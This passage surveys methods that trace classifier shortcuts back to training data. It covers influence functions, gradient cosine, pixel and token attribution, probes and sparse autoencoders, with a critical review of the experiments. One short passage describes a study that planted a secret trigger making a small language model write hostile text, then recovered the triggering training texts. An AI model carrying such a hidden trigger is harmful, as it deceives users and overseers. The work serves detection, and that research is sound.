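Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. In ordinary training data, a hypothesis that repeats the words of its premise is usually implied by it, so a classifier can do well by checking for shared words. Such a classifier would wrongly predict that "The judge thanked the clerk" implies "The clerk thanked the judge". HANS is a test set of such pairs, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise but only half of the hypotheses follow from it. The shortcut comes from ordinary training data rather than being planted there, but researchers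 still know which feature to look for because every HANS pair has this word overlap.

In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov trained a classifier based on the language model BERT on 10,000 ordinary sentence pairs. They used influence functions to rank these pairs by their influence on the classifier's predictions for 30 HANS examples. To check the ranking, they retrained the classifier without the 10% of pairs that most favoured a prediction. This lowered its confidence in that prediction by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% made almost no difference.

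They expected high overlap at both ends of the ranking, because a pair with high overlap and the opposite label should push against the prediction about as strongly. To measure this, they fitted a curve to the overlap of the training pairs:

$$\text{overlap} = a + b\,s + c\,s^2$$

Here $s$ is the influence score in standard deviations, and a positive $c$ means that overlap rises towards both ends of the range of influence scores. The average $c$ was about 0.0033 for the HANS examples and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary test pairs. If overlap runs from 0 to 1, a $c$ of 0.0033 adds about 0.33 to the overlap of a training pair whose influence score is ten standard deviations from the average.

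The curve was almost the same whether the classifier had called the HANS hypothesis implied (0.00328) or not implied (0.00330). Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov concluded that the classifier still recognised the overlap when it answered "not implied". The ranking may instead favour training pairs that resemble the test pair, whether or not the resemblance decided the answer. The same doubt applies to their experiment of adding "not" to the hypotheses, in which $c$ for overlap fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and $c$ for negation rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. The lists changed with the content of the test sentence, but this does not show how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The researchers themselves called the presence of a feature among the top examples a "necessary" but not "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model had used it.

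Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, compared several scores for ranking training examples by influence, along with a random baseline. They used sentence pairs from the HANS test set for which their classifier had wrongly predicted that the first sentence implies the second. For each of these errors, they ranked the training pairs and measured the average word overlap between the two sentences in the ten top-ranked pairs.

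| Ranking | Average overlap, top ten |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.40 |
| Similarity in a text model not trained on the task | 0.39 |
| Representer points | 0.35 |
| Influence function | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.44 |
| Relative influence | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.56 |
| Similarity in the classifier's own representation | 0.56 |

The classifier very probably made these mistakes because of the overlap, yet the influence function's lists showed little more overlap than random lists. This is probably partly because pairs that fit the shortcut are easy for the classifier, so harder pairs rank highest. Pezeshkpour and colleagues did find that high-loss examples dominated the influence function's rankings. Scores that ignore gradient length did better, and so did plain similarity in the classifier's representation. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*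 (2021) later found the same advantage for similarity measures.

The control in the second row of the table, similarity in a text model that was not trained on the task, showed no extra overlap, so the extra overlap in the last three rows must come from something the classifier learned. But the effect is small enough that someone reading ten sentence pairs with an average overlap of 0.56, instead of the normal 0.40, could easily miss it unless they counted shared words.

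High overlap is also a questionable goal for a ranking. *Revealing the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models* (2024) counts a method as better at finding artifacts if its top training examples have more overlap. Sorting the training pairs by overlap would therefore score best, even though it ignores the classifier.

### Comparing examples within one class

In *Influence Tuning*, Han and Tsvetkov (2021) planted a shortcut that can be distinguished from the class. Their classifier had to separate short texts from long ones. They put marker word A at the start of about 90% of the short texts and marker word B at the start of about 90% of the long ones, and swapped the markers in the rest. For a long test text with marker B, they could then compare the gradient cosines of long training texts with marker B and long training texts with marker A. If the scores depended only on the class, both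 groups would have the same scores. For a typical example, the texts with the matching marker scored 0.15 higher on average, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The gap shows that the score responds to the marker, but not necessarily that the classifier's predictions depend on it. In a two-class logistic regression, a shared marker would raise the gradient cosine even if the model gave the marker no weight. This is less of a concern in a deep network like Han and Tsvetkov's. They also found that classifiers trained with a penalty on the gap relied less on planted shortcuts than classifiers trained with an established alternative. One would expect this if the gap reflects reliance on the shortcut, but the penalty may work more simply, by making the network represent texts with different markers alike.

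Their method requires knowing which word is the marker, since somebody has to sort the training texts into the two groups.

### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

The planted-background experiment by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, has no such separation. They cut birds and dogs out of their photographs and pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. A network trained on 4,300 photographs of each class learned the backgrounds. When shown skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, it chose the matching class 97% of the time.

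Adebayo and colleagues then used influence functions to rank the training photographs for each of 50 test inputs with a planted background. On average, 91% of the top 86 photographs (the top 1%) had the planted background, with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points. They took this as a sign that influence functions might help find such faults, but cautioned that confirming it would need much more testing.

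The 91% is weak evidence that the network learned the planted backgrounds, because a network that recognised wings and ignored the sky could have produced the same figure. Every training photograph had one of the two backgrounds, so the figure is presumably the share of chosen photographs with the same background as the test input. A random choice would score about 50%. Choosing any photographs of the same class would score 100%, better than the influence function, because every bird was on a sky and every dog on bamboo.

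A bird on a bamboo background would have made a better test input. If dogs on bamboo had helped the network classify the bird as a dog, the animal's shape could not have explained their rank. Another solution would be to plant the background in only part of each class, as Yolcu and colleagues did with their marks.

### Tags, stripes and blur

The same group later ran a larger study comparing models that rely on a shortcut with models that do not. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand radiograph, grading arthritis from a knee radiograph, and recognising ten breeds of dog. The planted shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each shortcut went with a single class, such as hands from before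 puberty.

To confirm that a model relied on the shortcut, they defined a spurious score. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted class of image $x$, let $x+s$ be the same image with the shortcut added, and let $j$ be the class that goes with the shortcut. The score is

$$P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag changes the model's prediction to "before puberty" for 90% of the images it had placed in other classes. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as relying on the shortcut. Normal models had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts.

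Adebayo and colleagues then used three measures to compare the explanations that these models produced. For rankings, they summarised each list by its class agreement, the share of top-ranked training images with the test image's true class. They tested, at the 5% significance level, whether the distributions of class agreement differed.

| Measure | Comparison it makes | Result for rankings |
|---|---|---|
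| Signal known | Explanations from a model that relies on the shortcut, for test images that contain it, against the correct explanation | Significant difference, taken as detection |
| Signal unknown | Both kinds of model, on test images without the shortcut | No significant difference |
| False alarm | Both kinds of model, on test images with the shortcut | No significant difference |

When a test image contained the shortcut, a larger share of the top-ranked training images also contained it if the model relied on the shortcut than if it did not. This held for all three shortcuts, including the blur, on which the heat maps in the same study failed. The heat maps' average similarity to the correct region, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.35 for the blur.

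The baseline is again a problem. In the paper's example, the tag is on every hand radiograph from before puberty, so every image in a list drawn from that class will have it. The normal models were apparently trained on images without the tag, in which case their lists could not contain it. A stricter comparison would use two models trained on the same tagged images, where only one model had learned to use the tag.

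When the test image did not contain the shortcut, class agreement did not reveal that anything was wrong. When the shortcut was present, class agreement could mislead, because it improved in models that relied on the shortcut. Someone who took it as a sign of quality would have preferred the faulty model, which is why Adebayo and colleagues warn of "illusory confidence". These results are directly relevant to the class test proposed by Hanawa and colleagues, because class agreement is based on that test.

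However, class agreement ignores what the training images look like. If someone looked at the ten most influential training radiographs for an untagged hand from before puberty and found a tag on all of them, they might well become suspicious, even if class agreement was the same as for a normal model. The test for unknown signals therefore shows that class agreement cannot distinguish the models, but it doesn't show what a person might notice in the images. Adebayo and colleagues studied that separately, with 200 participants.

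The false-alarm result is difficult to interpret. By the paper's definition, similar explanations from both kinds of model mean a risk of false alarms. Yet the paper counted the same result in favour of a method based on user-defined concepts. Also, a test that finds no significant difference does not prove there is none.

Influence functions are unreliable in deep networks, so Adebayo and colleagues trained a logistic regression to imitate each network and ranked the training images by their influence on the regression. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the original network. That is close, but if the rankings fail to tell the networks apart, the imperfect imitation could be part of the reason.

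### Why the shortcut has to be in the test point

The favourable experiments all used test points that contained the feature: a child, a sentence pair with total overlap, a text with marker B, an animal on a planted background. The one clear failure came from test images without it. A small calculation shows why this difference matters. Each radiograph has two numbers, one for the shape of the bones and one for the tag (1 if present, 0 if absent). Two training radiographs of the same class are $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0.5, 0)$, and the model's error is equal on both. If we ignore the curvature, their scores are proportional to their dot products with the test radiograph.

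| Test radiograph | Tagged training radiograph | Untagged training radiograph |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tag, (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| With the tag, (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The tag moves the first training radiograph up the list only when the test radiograph also has a tag. The calculation doesn't include the model's weight on the tag, so in a linear model even the second row is only weak confirmation that the model uses the tag. The five-point example had the same gap between what a list contains and what a model relies on.

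A ranking can therefore support the suspicion that a model relies on a shortcut, if the test point contains the suspected shortcut and the comparison controls for class. But anyone who suspects a tag, and can add it to an image, can test the suspicion more directly by adding the tag and seeing whether the prediction changes. Adebayo and colleagues used this test to decide which of their models relied on a shortcut. The ranking also identifies training images that may have taught the model to use the tag, which is useful for correcting the data.

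The evidence is worse for unsuspected shortcuts, though it leaves some chance of finding them. The measure for unknown signals represents a user who does not know about the shortcut by using a test image that does not contain it. But a user who has never thought about tags may still come across a tagged image, especially when looking into errors, since a shortcut causes errors on images that have it but belong to another class. Koh and Liang's misclassified child was an example. If someone investigating such an error found four children at the top of the list, far ahead of everyone else, they could plausibly discover the problem without suspecting it beforehand. With a common shortcut and no such outliers, they would have to notice the tag among everything else that the top-ranked images share.

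### From planted features to natural ones

Planted features are usually much easier to isolate than natural ones. A tag has sharp edges, looks the same in every image and is unrelated to the bones. A clownfish's stripes vary with its pose and the lighting, and they appear alongside an orange body and a reef. Success with a tag is therefore weak evidence that a reader could separate stripes from the features that accompany them. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses an obvious planted pattern will probably miss a subtler one in the same position.

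The models are also extreme cases. Adebayo and colleagues required a spurious score above 0.85 or below 0.1, which excluded every model that relies moderately on a shortcut. Classifiers may often rely moderately on natural shortcuts. The tench classifier, for example, could recognise the fish without the angler's hands. Bacha and George covered more of the range by varying the share of training images that carried a planted patch.

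Natural features also raise the question of what counts as a shortcut, which depends on the task and its intended solution, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). A hospital tag clearly should not be used to judge the age of a hand. But the background of an insect photograph may be a legitimate clue, as Kabra and colleagues argued, and experiments with planted tags cannot settle whether a classifier should use it.

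The comparison between HANS and ordinary sentence pairs is the closest of these experiments to a natural test, because word overlap is a shortcut that arose without being planted. The link between overlap and influence was only about a fifth as strong on the ordinary pairs as on HANS. The classifier may have relied on overlap less for the ordinary pairs, as Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov concluded, or the ranking may have been less able to show that reliance. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring the reliance directly, for instance by rewording the ordinary sentences to change their overlap but not their meaning.

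## Locating the feature inside an influential example

A ranking gives each training photograph a single score, which cannot show whether the stripes or the reef made the photograph influential. But that score depends on the photograph's pixels, just as a classifier's answer depends on the pixels of its input. Methods that trace an answer back to parts of the input can therefore also trace an influence score back to parts of the training photograph. This is called training feature attribution, and it scores the parts of a training point by their effect on the prediction for a test point.

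### Changing part of a training point

The idea comes from the score Koh and Liang used to pick out the child indicator in their hospital records. That score estimates the effect of a small change to a training point, but the same comparison of gradients can also estimate the effect of larger changes, such as deleting a word or painting over a reef in grey. Each change requires one extra gradient. For photographs, differentiating the score with respect to the pixels takes less computation, because it gives a value for every pixel at once. Koh and Liang remarked that this could identify the features of a training point most responsible for a prediction, but for images they used it to build the invisibly altered photographs that flipped predictions.

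In a linear model, influence can be split exactly between features. Bacha and George show this with a ridge regression on two features. One training point has the second feature, and all the others have only the first. For a test point with only the second feature, the whole prediction comes from that feature of the one training point that has it.

The example works so well because the two features never occur together. In the earlier five-point example, stripes and a reef usually do. Let $A$ be the inverse of the matrix that multiplies $w$ in that example. The contribution of training point $i$ through feature $k$ is then

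$$y_i\,x_{ik}\,(A\,x_{\text{test}})_k$$

For the model that gives stripes seven times the weight of the reef, and an ordinary test fish $(1,1)$, $A\,x_{\text{test}}$ is $\left(\tfrac19,\tfrac19\right)$, so each training fish on a reef contributes $\tfrac19$ through its stripes and $\tfrac19$ through its reef. Replacing the fifth training point with a plain fish on a reef gives the reef seven times the weight of stripes, but $A$ and both contributions stay the same. Even an exact map of the influential photograph would therefore mark stripes and reef equally for both models, although one relies mainly on stripes and the other mainly on the reef.

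### Words in reviews and tweets

Researchers first used training feature attribution as an explanation method on text, where the parts are words that usually mean something on their own. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* introduced the term. Its method ranks the training texts by their influence on the prediction for a test text, then scores the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the top texts. A reader can look at the highlighted texts, or a program can count which tokens most often score highest in the most and least influential 10% of texts. A variant skips the token scores and trains a small classifier to tell the most influential texts from the least influential by their words.

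The researchers tested this on two known shortcuts, using classifiers based on BERT. The first was the rating, such as "8/10", that some film reviews include. In 100 test reviews with ratings, replacing each rating with the opposite extreme changed 38% of the predictions, so the classifier did use the ratings. A method succeeded on a review if a number from 1 to 10 was among its top five tokens. The second shortcut was word overlap in the HANS sentence pairs, where a method succeeded if its top token from a training pair occurred in both sentences.

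| Method | Rating found | Overlapping word found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Heat map of the test text | 64% to 78% | not applicable |
| Relative influence, all tokens equal | 0% | 32.0% |
| Relative influence with token scores | 78% to 98% | 37.9% to 39.5% |
| Similarity ranking with token scores | 53% to 84% | 71.6% to 80.9% |

The ranges cover two ways of computing the token scores. The variant with the small word classifier found the rating in 99% of reviews when combined with the similarity ranking, but in only 48% with relative influence. The best combinations clearly beat a heat map of the test review. However, no combination was best at both tasks, so someone looking for an unknown shortcut would not know which to choose. On sentence pairs, token scores hardly improved on relative influence alone. Heat maps of the test pair cannot reveal overlap, because every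 word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise.

The method also found candidate features that nobody had planted. A classifier of abusive tweets made mistakes that the researchers could not explain by reading the influential tweets. They counted the top tokens in those tweets, excluding words from a list of hate speech terms, and got "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". They then masked each token in the test tweets. Masking "white" changed 33.3% of predictions and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for a random token. This confirms that the classifier responds to these tokens, but not all of them are shortcuts, since "white trash" is an insult and both words are relevant to detecting abuse.

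In another case, the researchers read the influential examples for a model that answers yes-or-no questions about a passage. Questions like "Is X the same as Y?" tended to have influential training questions of the same form, which led the researchers to test the model on reworded questions. Rewording them as "Is X different from Y?" should have reversed every answer, but only 23% changed. Rewording them as "Is X and Y the same?", which keeps the meaning, changed 10% of the answers.

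The approach requires test texts that the shortcut affects, and the researchers call this requirement its biggest caveat.

### Regions of photographs

A single pixel means very little, so a map of an influential photograph is harder to read than a list of words. Bacha and George start from the gradient cosine, the angle-based score that ignores gradient length, because it did best on Hanawa and colleagues' tests. When they tried influence functions instead, the lists filled up with outliers. Call the score $S(x, z_{\text{test}})$, where $x$ is the training image. Their map is

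$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,S(x+\eta_j,\;z_{\text{test}})$$

Each $\eta_j$ is random noise added to the image, and $m$ is about 50. The gradient $\nabla_x S$ is how fast the score changes with each pixel. In a deep network this rate can jump erratically between images that look identical, and averaging over noisy copies smooths out the jumps.

The maps change with the test image, as they should. Bacha and George took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it further on photographs of 20 kinds of object. For a training photograph that contains a person and a dog, the map marks the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when it is labelled "dog". A map can also help explain a mistake. The network classified one test image of a sheep as a dog. A harmful training photograph for that image showed both a dog and a sheep, and the map marked the dog.

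An experiment tested whether the marked pixels matter, using a small network trained on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images. For each of 50 test images, the 20 most helpful images were picked from the remaining 10%. Only the highest-scoring pixels of each were kept, the rest were filled in with the average colour of the data set, and the network was trained for one step on the result. The comparison kept the same number of pixels, chosen at random. The table gives the average change in test loss, where a more negative number means a more helpful image.

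| Pixels kept | Random pixels | Top pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The maps contain information about which pixels matter. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the test loss by 0.161 more than keeping random pixels did (95% confidence interval 0.108 to 0.215). The difference was significant when up to 60% of pixels were kept, but not at 70%.

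It is less clear how much the selected pixels help. About half of the gap at 20% arises because the random pixels made the network worse. Scattered pixels on a plain background don't look like a natural photograph, so a fairer control would keep a connected block of the same size, or the object. The top 10% of pixels also helped twice as much as the top 20%, which is odd because adding the next most useful pixels should not halve the benefit if the map ordered them correctly. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat 1,000 pairs of images as independent although the pairs involve only 50 test images. The experiment also used images the network had never trained on. It therefore measures what the network would learn from them next, which may differ from what it learned from its actual training images.

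### A red patch on the sheep

Bacha and George trained a network to tell sheep from cows, and gave it a shortcut by putting a red square in the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. The test photographs had no squares, and the network often classified the sheep in them as cows.

Grad-CAM, a standard heat-map method, highlighted mainly the sheep in one of these misclassified photographs. It could not have highlighted the square, which was not in the photograph. The training photographs that the gradient cosine then ranked highest showed sheep with the square, and the map of the most influential one marked the square.

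Adebayo and colleagues found that class agreement gave no warning in this situation. A person looking at the top-ranked sheep might have spotted the conspicuous red square without a map. The map would help more with a less obvious shortcut, as long as it marks the square because the network relies on it.

A map of the score may also mark a feature because it makes the two examples different. Suppose the earlier radiographs, described by bone shape and tag, are an untagged test radiograph $(1,0)$ and a tagged training radiograph $(0.5,1)$ of the same class. In a two-class logistic regression, their gradient cosine is the cosine between the two inputs, which is 0.45. Without the tag it would be 1. The score therefore depends strongly on the tag, and a map of the score would mark the tag even if the model gave it no weight.

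A deep network compares its own representations, so a network that had no representation of red squares would not have this problem. But Bacha and George started with a network trained on ImageNet, and such a network can probably represent a red square whether or not it uses one to recognise sheep. A second network, trained on photographs in which sheep and cows have the square equally often, would be the control that settles the matter. If its maps also marked the square, the marking would be little evidence that a network relies on the square.

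A further experiment comes closer to such a control. Bacha and George trained small networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars, and varied the share of training dogs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100% in 17 steps. They then added the patch to test images of ships. As more training dogs had the patch, the networks classified more of the patched ships as dogs, and a growing share of the highest-scoring pixels in the harmful training images lay inside the patch. The networks could still recognise dogs without the patch until nearly all the training dogs had one.

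This link between reliance and the maps is the best evidence for the method so far. But part of the increase may occur simply because more of the harmful images have the patch when more dogs do, which gives the maps more patches to mark. The test images also contained the patch, so the evidence for test images without it still comes from the sheep.

Gradient heat maps have often proved unreliable. Bacha and George cite research which found that some of them look much the same after the network's parameters are replaced with random numbers or the training labels are shuffled. Such a map may only trace the edges in the photograph. The same check could be applied to maps of training images, but Bacha and George do not report doing so. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the noise they smooth away is meaningless or reflects something the network has learned. Researchers must use their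 judgement to choose the amount of smoothing and the type of network. Maps from a vision transformer, which processes an image in square tiles, are divided into tiles of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Tracing a concept back to photographs

A map can mark the body of a clownfish, but it can't show whether the classifier uses the colour, stripes or outline, because all three occupy the same pixels. Some researchers therefore look for the feature inside the network. They collect images that show a concept and images that don't, then train a linear classifier, called a probe, to separate the two groups using one layer's activations (the numbers that the layer computes). The probe's weights form a vector in activation space, which the researchers use as the concept's direction. The further an image's activations lie along the "snake" direction, the more strongly the network is said to represent "snake"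 for that image.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) investigated which training images led a network to learn such a direction. They trained 20 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on a tenth of ImageNet and fitted probes for two concepts, snakes and transitions from fine to coarse detail (such as fur against a smooth background). They cut each network off at the chosen layer, attached the probe, and used TRAK to rank the original training images by their influence on the probe's output.

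For snakes, the top images in an early layer had snake-like textures, while those in deeper layers showed whole snakes. This fits the common view that networks build objects out of textures. But when Konz and colleagues restricted the probe to a few activations, nearly all the top images instead had a honeycomb texture resembling scales.

Konz and colleagues removed the 100, 1,000 or 10,000 highest-ranked images, retrained the networks and fitted new probes. Surprisingly, the new probes detected both concepts as well as before. The researchers concluded that networks learn a concept from many examples and that no small group is essential.

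That may be true, but the test was unlikely to show anything else. The training set had only about 2,200 photographs of snakes, so most of the 10,000 removed images did not show snakes. The probe also kept all its original training examples, including the snakes. A network trained without snakes might still represent scales and curved shapes well enough for a probe to find snakes. Removing every snake from the network's training data would show whether the probe's accuracy can fall at all. For the other concept, the researchers measured accuracy on only 20 images, so each image accounted for five percentage points. They had also noted that most photographs contain edges from which a network could learn something similar.

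Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, ran a comparable test on language models and did find an effect. They studied induction heads, small components that continue a repeated pattern: after "A B" has appeared once, they make "B" more likely to follow the next "A". The researchers replaced the test loss in the influence function with a measure of how well such a head works, then retrained four small models with 14 to 160 million parameters. When they ignored the most influential samples, up to 10% of the training samples, the heads appeared later. Duplicating those samples made the heads appear sooner, and doing the same with random samples made little difference. All the models eventually developed heads of similar strength, so the influential samples affected how soon the feature appeared, but the rest of the data was enough to produce it.

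Chen and colleagues also used their ranking to identify a feature. The top samples were full of repetition, such as XML code, tables and strings of the same few letters. The researchers had a language model describe these patterns and write programs that generate new text containing them. Training on this text made induction heads form sooner in every model size they tried. They had therefore correctly identified repetition as what the top samples shared, at least in a case where it was already known that induction heads handle repeated text.

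### Male and female gorillas

A probe shows that a network represents a concept, but not that the network uses it. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) checked both in a vision transformer that recognises individual gorillas in camera-trap pictures. The model was trained to represent pictures of the same gorilla similarly and pictures of different gorillas differently, without any labels for sex or age.

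Probes found both sex and age, with AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.89 on gorillas that neither the network nor the probes had been trained on. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores, for example, a random male higher than a random female, so guessing gives 0.5.) To test whether the network used the sex direction, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations in a middle layer and checked which other gorilla the network then ranked as most similar. For 24% of the pictures, the match changed from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex. Random directions of the same length did this for fewer than 4%. For age, the intervention worked only at strengths that also disrupted the representation.

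They then split the probe's answer into contributions from its training pictures, as the representer point method does. Blackbacks, males that are not fully mature, were four times as common among the most important pictures as in the data. Blackbacks are hard to tell from adult females, so their pictures tend to lie near the probe's boundary, and pictures near a boundary do the most to determine where it lies. It would therefore be wrong to assume that the most important pictures show typical males.

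Nolting and colleagues also retrained the probe without each gorilla in turn. This changed the AUROC by at most 0.016, and leaving out some of the gorillas that contributed most to the direction improved it. An example can therefore contribute a lot to the direction without being necessary for the probe's performance.

As with the frozen layers in Koh and Liang's dog and fish experiment, these pictures cannot show where the feature came from, because the original network could already separate the sexes about equally well before it was given any of the gorilla training pictures.

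The researchers combined the contributions with heat maps, which mostly marked faces and sex-related anatomy. In pictures of females nursing an infant, the maps often marked the infant as well. The infant would be an understandable shortcut, since only females nurse, but the researchers describe it only as a potential one. Covering up the infants would be a simple way to check. The researchers also warn that the maps of a test picture look much alike whichever training picture it is paired with, because the network's representations all point in similar directions. Ten maps of the same test picture that mark the infant are therefore little better evidence than one.

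### Replacing the test example with a concept

Konz and colleagues and the gorilla study both explain a probe's answers. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead put the concept direction into the influence function of the full model. They wanted to find the training texts that give language models broad traits such as malice or flattery. A single test answer represents a trait poorly, and the texts ranked as most influential on that answer often share its words and topics but have little to do with the trait.

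Let $a(x)$ be the activations of one layer for input $x$, and $v$ the direction of the trait. The activation of the trait is $f_v(x) = v^\top a(x)$, which replaces the test loss:

$$\text{concept influence} = -\nabla_\theta f_v(x_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Because of the minus sign, a positive score means that training on $z$ strengthens the trait. The formula still needs a test input, so Kowal and colleagues used answers that showed the trait most clearly. But the gradient now reflects the trait in those answers rather than their exact words.

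One test answer gave violent advice on revenge and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. The ordinary influence function identified groups of training texts about legal terms, tax relief and food, while concept influence identified texts about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

To test the rankings, the researchers trained two language models on four sets of texts in which half the answers were bad: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or wrong arithmetic. They removed the texts with the highest or lowest scores, retrained the models, and had another language model rate their answers for malice from 0 to 100. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, concept influence separated the texts better than ordinary influence on all four sets. With insecure code, training on all the texts gave a malice score of about 1, and training on only the most influential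 ones gave about 10.

The task was harder with ordinary influence functions, which used only examples of malice, whereas concept influence also used a direction representing malice. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of knowing the concept. The advantage was smaller on a dataset of more realistic conversations between people and assistants. There, concept influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence when the researchers kept only a small part of the data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%.

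A much faster score uses only the product $v^\top a(z)$, which measures how strongly the concept is present in the training text itself. It took 57 seconds to score 1,000 texts, compared with 1,170 for concept influence, and performed best of all the methods on the realistic conversations. The score finds texts that contain the concept, and these are often the texts from which the model learns it. On the arithmetic data, however, it sometimes failed completely. Wrong sums do not look malicious, so only a method that estimates the effect of training could find the harmful ones.

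### From internal features back to words

Yu, Ghosal and Gan (2026), in *Correcting Influence*, look for influential words without choosing a concept first. In models that predict text one token at a time, the training loss is a sum over tokens, so researchers can split the sum to give each token its own influence score. Yu and colleagues object that neighbouring words depend heavily on one another, so the score for one word also includes effects of the words around it. Researchers also can't split the loss this way for a classifier, which has one label for the entire text.

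Their solution uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that rewrites the activations of a layer as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given input, and then reconstructs the original activations from the list. The hope is that each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Yu and colleagues insert the autoencoder into the middle of a language model and treat everything after it as the model to be explained. If $r_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in a training text and $S$ is the influence score of that text, the influence of the feature is

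$$r_j\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial r_j}$$

Bacha and George take the same kind of derivative with respect to pixels. The factor $r_j$ gives absent features a score of zero. A final step highlights the words where the influential features are active.

The autoencoder's features overlap far less than the representations of the input words or the layer's ordinary activations. In one model, 98.7% of pairs of autoencoder features had a correlation between -0.1 and 0.1, compared with 64.9% of pairs for the input words and 2.0% for the ordinary activations. Inserting the autoencoder lowered accuracy on a set of science questions from 72.8% to 70.4% in one model and from 77.6% to 76.8% in the other.

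Yu and colleagues then switched off the 25 to 200 most influential features while the models answered multiple-choice questions. This changed more answers than switching off the strongest features, the most frequent ones or a random selection. Keeping only the influential features also preserved more of the answers. These results are good evidence that the models use the influential features. They don't test the connection to the training data, because the researchers never retrained a model after removing or altering a training text.

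Yu and colleagues' main example is a question about why the Earth's rotation makes the constellation Orion seem to move. The most influential training question was about when the rotating Earth makes stars appear to move across the sky, and the highlighted words included "Earth rotating", "on its axis" and "appear". They interpret this as a shared concept rather than shared wording, but the two questions share both, so the example can't show which one made the training question influential. A training question that described the same motion in other words would better support their interpretation.

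The paper acknowledges several limits. An autoencoder feature may mix several concepts, or one concept may be spread over several features. The highlighting is a projection of the scores and can blur when several words activate the same feature. The paper also does not compare its method with standard rankings.

### What the analyst has to know beforehand

These methods differ most in how much of the answer somebody has to supply.

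| Level | What the analyst supplies | What the method can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Region of a photograph | A test photograph that the feature affects | Features with no particular place, such as blur or overall colour |
| Word in a text | Test texts that the feature affects | Patterns that involve several words |
| Autoencoder feature | A test text and a trained autoencoder | Concepts that the autoencoder mixes or splits |
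| Concept direction | Examples with and without the concept | Anything that the analyst did not think of |

Region maps need the least prior knowledge, so they are the most useful for finding a shortcut that nobody suspects. However, the reader has to name the feature in the marked region. This is easy for a red square in a corner but hard for a clownfish, because the map doesn't show which property of the fish matters. Highlighted words make the feature easier to name, though someone still has to notice that the words all occur in both sentences, or that the questions all have the same form.

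With a concept direction, the analyst does not have to guess what to call the feature, because they named the concept at the start. This method is suited to confirming that a classifier has learned a suspected feature and finding the training data behind it. It is especially useful for features that are hard to add to a test input, such as the sex of a gorilla or a malicious tone, whereas a tag can simply be inserted.

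Kowal and colleagues describe one way to find a feature's direction without having to guess what the feature is. They trained a small language model to write hostile text whenever a secret trigger appeared. Then they used crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to compare the model's internal features before and after this training, and selected the new ones. When they ranked the training texts by influence on those features, the texts with the trigger came near the top, with an average precision of about 0.95, although the method was not given the trigger. The method requires a copy of the model from before it learned the feature.

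## Finding shared features by comparing many rankings

The training photographs that most influence the prediction for one clownfish could share any of several features, because orange bodies, white stripes, anemones and blue water tend to appear together. Influence scores are also unstable in deep networks, and Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, warn that judging a ranking by its top examples is "often subjective and unreliable". Comparing the rankings for many test photographs can narrow the choice. Suppose the same training photographs influence the predictions for a yellow warbler, a yellow finch and a sparrow beside a yellow sign. These test photographs differ in species, pose and background, so yellow is a much better candidate for the shared feature than it would be from the warbler's ranking alone.

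To compare rankings, researchers treat the influence scores for one test point as a vector with one entry per training point. The hundredth entry always refers to the hundredth training photograph, so a program can compare vectors from different test points and different networks. Two test points with similar vectors depend on the same training data and may share a feature.

The earlier five-point example shows what this adds. For the model that relies mainly on stripes, the training points contribute these shares to three predictions:

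| Test fish | Each of the four original points | The striped fish without a reef |
|---|---|---|
| Stripes and a reef | 2/9 | 0 |
| Stripes, no reef | 0 | 2/3 |
| Reef, no stripes | 0 | −2/3 |

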